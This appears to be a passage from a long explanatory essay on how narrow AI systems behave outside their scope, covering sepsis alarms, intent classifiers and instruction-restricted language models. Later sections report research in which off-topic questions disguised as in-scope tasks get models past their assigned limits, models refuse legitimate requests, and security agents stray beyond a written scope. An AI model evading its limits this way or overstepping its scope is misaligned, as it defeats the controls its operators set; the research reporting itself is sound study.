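Version 2 is more accurate than version 1, which ran silently on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 at the worst site to 0.84 at the best, a gap of 0.19. With version 2, the gap was 0.10.

The pattern from the nine hospitals partly held. The two academic centers, which had the most sepsis, had the lowest AUROCs. But Oregon had more sepsis than Michigan and did better. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest another factor, that version 2 may be better at finding sepsis that begins before the patient arrives. Only 39% of Michigan's cases began in the emergency department, against 72% of Emory's. With only four sites, though, some variable could easily fit by chance. An administrator at a large cancer center could reasonably have expected worse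 results than one at a community hospital, but could not have predicted how much worse they would be.

Version 2 does have one boundary that Epic states in advance. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and Epic recommends disregarding them. The effect of this rule depends on how fast a hospital's laboratory works. It excluded 10% of sepsis encounters at Emory and 30% at Michigan, so the AUROCs in the table leave out many patients whom the alarm couldn't have helped.

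The figures may also overstate the alarm's performance because doctors could see the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study's definition of sepsis requires. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

### What a fixed threshold would do

The thresholds were less predictable than the AUROCs. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have to set the alarm at 14 and Emory at 37. The thresholds don't follow the sepsis rate either, since Oregon had the highest rate and needed 29.

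Epic recommends starting with a threshold of 25 when evaluating version 2, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). That threshold would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. At the other three systems, it would catch at least 60% but flag more patients than the table shows. Tuttle and colleagues found that the version without local tuning caught 62% of cases at this threshold at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston. For catching 60% of cases, a threshold of 25 was therefore about right at Tufts, too high at Michigan and too low at Emory.

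This failure is silent because a score of 20 looks the same on the screen at every hospital, even though it is well above the 60% threshold at Michigan and well below it at Emory. Tuning doesn't remove the problem and may add to it, because it refits the model to each hospital's data, so two hospitals' scores may not be on the same scale. Wong, Currey and colleagues had no untuned sites for comparison, so they couldn't measure the effect of tuning.

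A hospital can choose its own threshold by running the alarm silently and comparing its scores with what happens to the patients. This takes time, because if 2% of encounters involve sepsis, the hospital needs about 5,000 encounters to see 100 cases. Even then, if the alarm catches 60 of them, the estimated detection rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Even if every hospital can measure the alarm's failures, those measurements don't necessarily predict how it will fail at the next hospital.

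The result also depends on whether a study evaluates the model once per patient or on every prediction. Most studies use each patient's highest score, as do the main results in the table. With that method, Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues used a similar method with a 12-hour limit and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85, with 21 to 35 alerts for each case caught.

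They recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. In a simulation at Tufts, however, silencing alerts for eight hours after each one cut the AUROC to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alarms suppressed later, correct ones. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a study of a locally trained model, found that accuracy and lead time varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. A difference between two hospitals' published figures may therefore come from how the model was evaluated rather than from the patients.

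In August 2025, 731 hospitals used version 2 of the alarm, and more than 100 organizations still used version 1. Each hospital can have a different problem with the same product, whereas Waymo's cars shared one fault.

### A sepsis model that held up

Sepsis Watch, a neural network from Duke University in North Carolina, did better when it was moved to other hospitals. Duke trained it on patients from 2014 and 2015 and has used it since 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, compared with 0.88 on Duke's own validation data, although the Ohio patients came from another state and a later period that included the pandemic.

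So a narrow model can keep working when it moves to a new hospital. But this test was easier than Epic's in some ways. It covered only the first 36 hours of visits that began in an emergency department, and all four departments belonged to one community health system. Epic's version 2 also had AUROCs of at least 0.90 at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Nobody ran the two models on the same patients, and Duke staff carried out much of the Ohio study themselves.

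Despite the steady AUROCs, Sepsis Watch caught very different shares of cases when the researchers set each department's threshold so that one alert in five was correct. The preprint reports that it caught 76% at the largest department but only 27% at a small standalone one, which had the highest AUROC of the four. Rarer sepsis may explain this, because the share of correct alerts depends on how common sepsis is, while AUROC doesn't. For either product, a hospital can't predict from a good AUROC elsewhere what its staff will experience at a given alert threshold.

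### Equal test scores, different models

Even if hospitals had similar patients and definitions, another obstacle to prediction would remain. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the usual test, which uses data held back from the same source as the training data. Models can get the right answers on that data by using different cues.

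The paper's simplest example is an epidemic. A standard epidemic model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so you can estimate that difference from the first weeks of data, but not β or D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 1.2 and D = 1. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 1.5% in the second.

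D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with cases where a model does better on its training data by relying on the wrong cue. For example, a skin cancer model relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Antibiotic orders in Epic's version 1 are a similar cue. Every model trained on such data will tend to have the same flaw, so someone who knows the data can predict it. With underspecification, two copies from the same training process can have different flaws, and no one can tell from the data which copy has which flaw.

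They demonstrated this on a hospital model similar in purpose to Epic's. It predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 US veterans. They trained 15 versions that differed only in their random starting values and in one component of the network. All 15 scored almost the same on the usual test. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't needed for the diagnosis, since these details reflect a hospital's routine as well as the patient's kidneys. Every change in performance was a drop, but its size varied between versions. In two versions that differed only in their starting values, the changes to the data altered decisions mostly for different patients and times.

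Similarly, ten models for detecting eye disease in diabetics differed more from one another on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Two of them were almost equally well calibrated on four familiar cameras but clearly differed on the fifth. If two clinics used different versions of the model and bought the same new camera, the confidence scores could be misleading at only one of them.

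Simple models can have this problem too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different selection of genetic variants from groups that tend to occur together. The models' performance on British participants was only weakly correlated with their performance on others, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

Broad initial training doesn't reliably make copies of a model more alike either. On heavily pixelated pictures, a broadly trained image model was right 55.5% of the time, compared with 19.7% for a narrower one, and accuracy varied less among its copies, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points compared with 2.4. On pictures with distorted contrast, the broadly trained model was again far more accurate, but its copies varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 0.8.

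Underspecification can't fully explain why Epic's version 1 performed differently across hospitals, because those hospitals used the same weights. It may matter more for version 2, since each hospital that tunes the model creates its own copy, and those copies could come to rely on different cues. The Ohio results are good evidence about the copy of Sepsis Watch that Duke trained, but because of underspecification, a new copy trained with the same method and data would need testing again.

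A partial remedy is to remove the cues a model shouldn't use, though this works only for cues that someone has thought of. When D'Amour and colleagues trained a kidney model without the time of day, it did just as well on the usual test. A hospital's staff may know that the timing of blood tests follows the ward rounds, and they can use that knowledge to rule out one failure in advance.

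## Intent classifiers faced with requests they were not built for

Customer-service software has a much clearer boundary than a sepsis alarm. Its developers list the requests a customer can make, called intents, and a classifier assigns each message to one of them. For example, it assigns "What's my balance?" to "check balance", and the software looks up the account. Any request that isn't on the list is out of scope.

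Most of the classifiers below start from BERT or RoBERTa, which learned from broad text before developers fine-tuned them on example requests. Strictly speaking, that makes them specialized systems, but the finished classifier has a very narrow task because it can output only an intent from its list. It can still confuse two supported requests, or mistake an unsupported request for a supported one and start the wrong action.

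### Why the classifier always picks something

The classifier calculates a score for each intent and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. With three intents and scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, the probability of the first is

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)).

Suppose the intents are "check balance", "transfer money" and "report lost card", and a question about a balance gets scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9%. Now suppose a customer types nonsense and the scores are −8, −9 and −10. The scores are far lower, but the probabilities are the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so the highest is always at least a third, and the formula has no term for "none of these".

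The usual remedy is to set a threshold. If the highest probability falls below it, the software asks the customer to rephrase or passes the message to a person. In this example, any threshold that rejects the nonsense also rejects the real question. A threshold helps only if unfamiliar messages tend to get lower probabilities than familiar ones.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large class of neural networks becomes nearly certain of its predictions far from the training data, in almost every direction. These networks use ReLUs, simple components that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no ReLU switches between the two, each class's score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The switches divide the space of possible inputs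 into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own weights and constants. A straight line can't re-enter a region it has left, so a line running outward from the center crosses a limited number of regions and then stays in the last one. From there on, every score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the top score and the others keeps growing, and the top probability approaches 100%.

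With two classes, the probability of the leading one is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). If the gap grows by 0.1 for each unit of distance, the network is 73% confident at a distance of 10 and over 99% confident at 50, even with no training data nearby. Dividing all the scores by 10 before computing the probabilities, a common way to make a model less confident, only moves the same confidence ten times further out. Anyone who knows the network's design can therefore predict, without running it, that it will be highly confident in its wrong answers far from the data.

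Other designs don't have this flaw. Hein and colleagues also showed that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by how close it is to individual training examples, gives every class nearly the same probability when the input is far from all of those examples.

The theorem applies to pure ReLU networks whose inputs can grow without limit. BERT isn't a pure ReLU network, and pixel values and typed sentences can't grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't prove that any particular chatbot is overconfident. But ordinary image classifiers behaved much as it describes. Hein and colleagues multiplied pictures of random noise by increasing factors until the classifier was 99.9% confident about them. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. Even after they cut the pixel values back to the valid range, each classifier was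 over 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the pictures.

Training can remove part of the problem. Hein and colleagues also trained an image classifier with ten object classes on noise they had adjusted to be as misleading as possible, penalizing the classifier for confident predictions on that noise. Its average confidence on ordinary noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. Its average confidence on photographs from another collection, with different object classes, was 76.4% with or without the extra training.

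### A test with requests that belong nowhere

Customers' unsupported requests are more like those photographs than like noise. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset, now known as CLINC150, to measure how well classifiers recognize such requests. It contains 150 requests for each of 150 intents, in ten fields such as banking, travel and cooking, and 1,200 out-of-scope requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Paid online workers wrote them all in the same short, informal style. Even with a fixed list of intents, people easily wrote requests that fell on the wrong side of the boundary. In tasks meant to produce out-of-scope requests, only about 69% of the results were out of scope.

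The classifiers did far better on requests they supported than on ones they didn't. BERT classified 96.9% of supported requests correctly but recognized only 40.3% of out-of-scope requests, even though its training included 100 examples of them as an extra class. Replacing the extra class with a probability threshold raised out-of-scope recognition to 52.3%, with 96.2% accuracy on supported requests. BERT still assigned 477 of the 1,000 out-of-scope test requests to supported intents.

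The classifiers recognized more out-of-scope requests when they were given more examples of them. With 250 examples, BERT recognized 59.2% and Rasa, a toolkit for building chatbots, recognized 66.0%, the best result in the study. But BERT was right on 96.7% of supported requests and Rasa on only 90.9%, so a buyer who chose between them on that measure would have got the one that missed more out-of-scope requests.

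### Near and far requests

Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) point out in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* that most of the out-of-scope requests in CLINC150 are easy for a bank's chatbot to rule out. They checked 100 of them and found that only four were about banking. A bank's chatbot also gets requests for banking services it doesn't offer. Researchers call these requests "near" because they belong to the same field as the supported ones, and call unrelated requests, such as asking a bank for a TV show, "far".

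Zhang and colleagues compared near and far requests by treating five of CLINC150's 15 banking intents as unsupported, choosing ones that resembled the other ten. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on five examples of each supported intent, caught 97.0% of far requests and 78.4% of near ones, with 83.8% accuracy on supported requests in both cases. On another dataset, with 50 closely related banking intents, it caught 83.1% of near requests, but at a threshold where it classified only 43.0% of supported requests correctly.

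Near requests are harder to catch, but it is easier to guess which ones the classifier will get wrong and how. RoBERTa tended to confuse particular unsupported intents with particular supported ones. For example, it took questions about when a bill is due for questions about how much the bill is, a mistake anyone could have expected after comparing the two lists of intents. Shared keywords were not the only cause. After Zhang and colleagues blanked out the most common ones, leaving little more of one question than "what day" and "my water", RoBERTa still chose the bill balance with 84% confidence, so it gave no useful warning of the error.

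Larger models have similar trouble. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes an attempt to recognize out-of-scope requests from a language model's internal activity. Requests just outside the scope were much harder to recognize than those far from it, because requests with different intents produced largely the same activity.

### When detection is impossible to learn

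Part of the difficulty would remain with any classifier. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of their 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when a method that learns only from familiar examples can succeed. To succeed by their definition, a method given enough examples must get arbitrarily close to the best available detector, whatever unfamiliar inputs arrive later.

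They proved that this is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a bank's chatbot supports credit cards but not mortgages, and customers with either product ask "how much do I owe?" The chatbot should accept the question if nearly all of them mean a credit card, and pass it on if most of them mean a mortgage. The training data contains only supported requests, so it is the same in both cases, and no method can learn from it which response is better.

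Fang and colleagues proved that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detectors built from standard fully connected networks can learn to tell them apart if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also found cases where detection can be learned, including images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

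Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that detection becomes possible in several cases the theory had ruled out if the number of examples needed is allowed to vary from case to case. This improves the theory, but it may not help a bank work out how many examples its own chatbot needs.

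A classifier can still do much better than a softmax threshold. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, use a small text model to turn each training request into a point in space. They group the points for each intent into two clusters and draw a boundary around each cluster, with a radius equal to the average distance of its points from the center plus a margin. A new request that falls outside every boundary is out of scope, even if it is much closer to one intent than to the others. This resembles the radial basis function network, because distance from the training examples counts as evidence against all the intents at once.

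With half of CLINC150's intents supported, this method had an F1 score of 92.0% on out-of-scope requests, compared with 63.7% for a softmax threshold. Its score fell from 95.0% with a quarter of the intents supported to 87.1% with three-quarters, perhaps partly because the test contained fewer out-of-scope requests when more intents were supported. But the full system was worse than the threshold method at sorting the requests it accepted. With three-quarters of the intents supported, its F1 score on those intents was 66.3%, compared with 83.7%. Xu and colleagues suggest replacing the small models that do this sorting.

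### Dedicated classifiers against large language models

A large language model can draw on information missing from the training examples. Its own training text covers mortgages even if the bank's examples never mention them. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared RoBERTa, fine-tuned on CLINC150, with Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given only the list of intents and the option of answering "out of scope". RoBERTa was right on 89.1% of the 5,500 test requests and Claude on 88.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the paper's published rates imply that the two models made very different errors.

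| | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 599 | 630 |
| Out-of-scope requests accepted | 419 | 144 |
| Supported requests given the wrong intent | about 170 | about 330 |
| Supported requests rejected | about 10 | about 160 |

Claude accepted only a third as many out-of-scope requests as RoBERTa, but it confused supported intents about twice as often. The errors in the last row do the least harm, because a customer whose request is turned away knows that something has gone wrong. Excluding these errors, RoBERTa made about 590 silent errors and Claude about 470, so Claude's advantage is much smaller than its out-of-scope score suggests. Claude may also have seen CLINC150 during training, since the dataset has been public since 2019. On an older and narrower dataset of questions about flights, RoBERTa was more accurate, at 95.9% compared with Claude's 84.1%.

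In another test, Rodrigues and Vas divided CLINC150's intents between two imaginary apps. A RoBERTa classifier trained for the first app was 96.8% accurate there and 0% accurate on the second, because it couldn't output any of the second app's intents. Claude was about 94% accurate on both when given the right list of intents for each app. An operator could have predicted that the classifier would get every request for the second app wrong, but not, from that alone, which action each request would trigger.

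Requests close to the supported ones are a harder test for a language model. *Navigating the Unknown* (Sali and Toraman, 2025) treated half of the intents in each of six datasets as unsupported and compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a small classifier that rejected anything below 90% confidence. GPT-4o could have answered some of the unsupported requests itself, and only its instructions restricted it to the supported intents. The table shows GPT-4o's results with up to ten examples per intent. The insurance requests come from real applications.

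| | Small classifier | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported requests caught, CLINC150 | 56.0% | 87.1% |
| Unsupported requests caught, BANKING77 | 42.5% | 54.9% |
| Unsupported requests caught, insurance | 85.6% | 70.7% |
| F1 score on supported requests, insurance | 72.3% | 91.1% |

The classifier caught more of the unsupported insurance requests, but it was much worse on the supported ones. It had only about five training examples per intent, so its confidence was probably low on nearly every request.

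GPT-4o also caught a smaller share of unsupported requests when the list of supported intents was longer. The share fell from 91.0% with 37 intents to 78.1% with 112 on CLINC150, and from 87.9% with 17 intents to 63.7% with 51 on the insurance data. These figures may not hold for newer models. On BANKING77, without any examples, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 71.6% on unsupported requests, whereas GPT-3.5 had scored 33.8% in an earlier study with somewhat different prompts and data.

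Language models and dedicated classifiers also miss different requests. *Prompting for the Unknown* (Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt, 2026) compared the majority vote of four open-weight language models with that of three dedicated classifiers, using five examples per intent.

| | Supported requests | Unsupported requests |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 84.6% | 19.4% |
| Only the classifiers right | 1.7% | 18.6% |
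| Only the language models right | 8.3% | 22.6% |
| Both wrong | 5.4% | 39.4% |

On unsupported requests, the language models were right 42% of the time and the classifiers 38%. Both were right on 19.4%, not far above the 16% expected if their errors were unrelated. Knowing which unsupported requests one system misses is therefore little help in predicting which ones the other will miss. This makes a replacement's behavior harder to predict, but it also makes disagreement between the two systems a useful warning. One system was right and the other wrong on 41% of unsupported requests, compared with only 10% of supported ones. Grote and colleagues suggest sending cases where the systems disagree to a person. The warning would still fail whenever both systems chose the same wrong intent.

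### Passing uncertain requests to a language model

A developer can also combine the two. In Sali and Toraman's version, the small classifier proposes an intent and the language model only checks it against examples. With GPT-4o, this setup caught 96.8% of unsupported requests on CLINC150 and did almost exactly as well on supported ones as the classifier alone. It also helped a weaker model, Llama 3.1-70B, which caught 56.8% alone and 95.1% as a checker. Results still depended heavily on the prompt's wording. On BANKING77, a more skeptical prompt raised the share GPT-4o caught from 62.7% to 84.0%, while the F1 score on supported requests fell from 93.0% to 89.7%.

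Checking every request with a language model is slow and costs money. In Rodrigues and Vas's tests, RoBERTa typically answered in 2.4 milliseconds and Claude in about a second. It is cheaper to send the language model only the requests the classifier is unsure about.

*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) measures that uncertainty by fine-tuning five models and comparing their probabilities. Differences between copies, which made the kidney models hard to predict, are used here as a warning of uncertainty. The language model then gets a shortlist of the most likely intents. This list contained the right intent slightly more than 90% of the time, so in nearly one case in ten the language model could not choose it.

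*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar arrangement on requests to real chatbots. The classifier, a smaller version of BERT, comes from a system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. A separate calculation measures how poorly the training examples account for a new request. If the result exceeds a threshold, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B chooses between the classifier's three most likely intents and "out of scope". Training Llama for this requires no real out-of-scope requests. Zaera and colleagues instead pair each ordinary request with three wrong intents and teach Llama to reject all three.

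On three public datasets, sending Llama only the requests that the classifier labeled with low confidence did not reduce accuracy. The average F1 score was 0.761 at the best threshold, compared with 0.757 when every request went to Llama. But this routing can't catch an out-of-scope request that the classifier labels with high confidence. Depending on the chatbot and the threshold, between 2% and 30% of out-of-scope requests never reached Llama, so the classifier gave them a supported intent without any warning. This matters most where out-of-scope requests are common. In the dataset from an online gaming company, they made up about 68% of the test.

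Sending every request to Llama doesn't solve the problem either. On data from the researchers' own system, Llama caught 40.3% of out-of-scope requests without fine-tuning and 69.8% with it. But about half of the requests the fine-tuned model rejected were ones the system supported.

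## General language models told to do only one job

A developer who wants a banking assistant can also take a general language model and give it written instructions for the job. Many products sold as specialized work this way. OpenAI's custom GPTs, for example, are ordinary ChatGPT with added instructions that set a role and manner, plus some tools, according to *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025). Other platforms offer similar products as "custom agents". *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes these as stored prompts, which some services let people publish and reuse through a marketplace.

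The boundary of such an assistant comes from its instructions rather than its abilities. Unlike a fixed-list classifier, a language model told to discuss only banking can still do fractions. Whether it will do them for a customer depends on which influences the reply more, its instructions or the customer's message.

### Off-topic questions in disguise

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) tested how well models keep to a single assigned job in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, including one that only books medical appointments. The instructions list what the assistant may and may not do, give a standard reply for everything else and include examples, so they are much more thorough than a one-line description of a role. The researchers ran the assistants on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

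Each assistant received 50 proper requests in English and 3,351 off-topic exam questions on subjects such as astronomy and law. It also received a disguised version of each off-topic question, which a language model had reworded to look like part of the assistant's job without changing the underlying question. In the paper's example, the appointment assistant refuses to write 8 2/4 as an improper fraction, but answers 17/2 when the message presents the number as a customer's transaction in a compliance audit.

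The score is the harmonic mean, 2AR / (A + R), of the share of proper requests accepted (A) and the share of off-topic questions refused (R), where R is the average of the rates for plain and disguised questions. The score is low if either share is low, so an assistant that accepts everything or refuses everything scores 0. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B accepted 99.6% of proper requests but refused only 70% of plain off-topic questions and 4% of disguised ones. Its R is therefore 37%, and its score is 54%.

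Lei and colleagues report that the models missed, on average, 12% of plain off-topic questions and 71% of disguised ones. The 12% figure looks too low. Their detailed English results for 12 models from six families average 30% for plain questions and 74% for disguised ones. The average for plain questions is near 12% only when it includes just the larger model in each family.

The 71% is not an estimate for ordinary use, since few customers disguise an exam question as a bank transaction. A correct answer about fractions also does a bank little harm. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that can't keep to an obvious limit can't be trusted with a complicated one. The warning is reasonable, but a model might still follow a ban on revealing customers' data more strictly than a ban on arithmetic.

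When the limit fails and the model answers a question outside its job, the answer looks like any other, so the customer gets no warning. It is also more likely to be wrong. Five models were 12 to 14 percentage points less accurate on exam questions reworded for a bank assistant than on the originals.

### Close relatives that fail differently

Most models predictably refused disguised questions less often than plain ones, but the size of the difference was harder to predict. The table shows the share of English off-topic questions that five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models refused, with and without a reasoning mode in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

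| | Plain, no reasoning | Plain, reasoning | Disguised, no reasoning | Disguised, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | 97% | 38% | 17% | 4% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 82% | 100% | 24% | 93% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 99% | 61% | 16% | 5% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 99% | 48% | 46% | 6% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 60% | 92% | 9% | 49% |

In reasoning mode, the 30B model refused 93% of disguised questions and the 32B model 4%, although they are nearly the same size and come from the same family. Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes a model more prone to justify accepting a request. That fits three of the five models, but the other two refused much more often with reasoning on. This may be because Alibaba released separately trained reasoning versions of the 30B and 4B models, while each of the other three uses one set of weights in both modes. Even a buyer who knew this would have had to test the models to learn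 which training helped.

Size doesn't reliably predict refusal either. Without reasoning, the 8B model refused more disguised questions than the 14B, 32B and 235B models. The 235B model refused 29% of them, compared with 40% when the same questions were in Chinese and 62% in Hindi.

Lei and colleagues also tested six closed models, which companies offer only as a service.

| | Proper requests accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
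|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1% |

The best two did very well, so a written rule can hold in most cases. But when the researchers further reworded a coding question that was outside the assistant's job, GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model answered it.

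The smaller closed models fail in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini have similar scores, but Flash-Lite answers most disguised questions, while GPT-4o mini refuses a third of proper requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses most disguised questions and answers almost all the plain ones, the opposite of the expected pattern. Switching an assistant from one of these models to another would change its boundary, even if the instructions stayed the same.

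All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. A newer test, *ScopeBench* (2026), covers AI agents that look for security holes in computer systems. Each agent attempts a task in two separate trials, first without a scope and then with a written one that sets out which systems it may touch. Models with very similar ability differed considerably in how well they kept to the scope, though the researchers call these results provisional. An agent that strays could do much more harm than a bank's chatbot, because it may break into someone else's live system.

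### Reminding the model of its role

Developers can try to strengthen the rule with longer instructions. Lei and colleagues divided their instructions into eight paragraphs and added them one at a time. With only the first, Llama 3.3 70B refused 18% of plain off-topic questions. It refused 85% with six paragraphs but only 71% with all eight. Mistral 24B refused 89% of plain off-topic questions from the start, so it had little room to improve on those. Adding paragraphs raised its refusals of disguised questions from 7% to 77%, but also lowered its acceptance of proper requests from 91% to 72%.

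A reminder placed after the user's message can help much more. Lei and colleagues tried two kinds. A role reminder tells the model to return to its original instructions before replying. A restating reminder tells it to reduce the user's message to its simplest form and then respond, which tends to remove the disguise.

The role reminder raised Llama 3.3 70B's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85% and barely reduced its acceptance of proper requests. Its score rose from 54% to 95%. Qwen-3 30B, without reasoning, went from 24% to 97%. But the same reminder cut the acceptance rate for proper requests from 74% to 37% in Google's Gemma-3 27B and from 97% to 57% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Either reminder raised GPT-5's overall score by about three points.

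The effect also depends on the language. In English, the role reminder slightly raised the share of proper requests that Mistral 24B accepted, but in Hindi it lowered that share from 67% to 19%. A developer who tested the reminder only in English would have missed this drop.

In some models, one failure makes further failures in the same conversation more likely. In a test with a human resources assistant, Llama 3.3 70B refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered one disguised question. Qwen-3 30B's refusal rate fell from 99.9% to 81%, while Mistral 24B and Gemma-3 27B still refused about 99%. Starting a new conversation after a suspicious exchange may therefore help with some models, but the exchange has to be detected first.

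A separate detector can recognize out-of-scope requests if it has a good description of the agent's job. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) raised a detector's F1 score on these requests from 8% to 76% by giving it an explicit profile of the agent's purpose and limits instead of the agent's raw configuration.

### Building the limit in by training

A developer who can change a model's weights can try to train the limit into it. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to restrict models of seven or eight billion parameters to chosen tasks. The simplest is a short instruction to answer only requests for those tasks, and all the other methods also use it.

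Fine-tuning trains the model to answer permitted requests and to say it cannot answer any others. Preference training shows the model a good and a bad reply to each request and makes the good one more likely. A probe is a small classifier trained to decide, from the model's internal activity, whether to let a request through, without changing the model itself.

Circuit Breakers, a method designed for dangerous requests, changes the model's internal activity. One part of the training penalizes any change in that activity on permitted requests. For off-topic requests, the other part penalizes the cosine similarity between the activity before training and the activity after it. This similarity is 1 if the two patterns point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Pushing the new pattern to a right angle usually wrecks the reply. The model may repeat one word over and over, which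 is a poor refusal but would not be mistaken for an answer.

The table shows one set of results for Mistral 7B. The permitted tasks were classifying, summarizing and writing text. The off-topic requests in training were math problems and exercises in working out the result of a described function. The new kinds of request, which appeared only in the test, were quiz-style questions and everyday requests such as recipes.

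| Requests rejected | Permitted | Off-topic, kinds seen in training | Off-topic, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Every trained method rejected at least 95% of off-topic requests of the kinds it was trained on, but fine-tuning rejected only 28% of requests of new kinds. The instruction alone rejected more of these than fine-tuning did, although the results varied a lot between tasks. A developer who tested the fine-tuned model only on familiar kinds would find that it rejected nearly all off-topic requests. The probe rejected the most requests of new kinds, but it also rejected almost a fifth of permitted requests.

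The result depends heavily on how varied the off-topic examples are. When Yunis and colleagues swapped the two groups of tasks, so that training included six kinds of off-topic request instead of two, rejection of the new kinds rose from 28% to 52% for fine-tuning and from 79% to 96% for Circuit Breakers. The swap also changed the permitted tasks, which may explain part of the gain.

A cleaner test allowed only one task, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and spread a fixed number of off-topic examples over more kinds. Fine-tuning became much better at rejecting new kinds as the variety grew, while Circuit Breakers did relatively well when there was little variety. Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples, so a developer gains more from collecting different kinds of off-topic request than more of the same.

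Finer limits are also possible. Yunis and colleagues restricted a model to summarizing news and had it reject requests for any other kind of summary. Preference training and fine-tuning worked much better when the training included examples of those other requests, while Circuit Breakers and the probe worked well even without them. This matters for requests just outside a bank's list of services, which are also the hardest for classifiers. None of the methods came close to stopping every deliberate attempt to get around the limit. Circuit Breakers was also difficult to set up, because small changes in the length of training caused large swings in the result.

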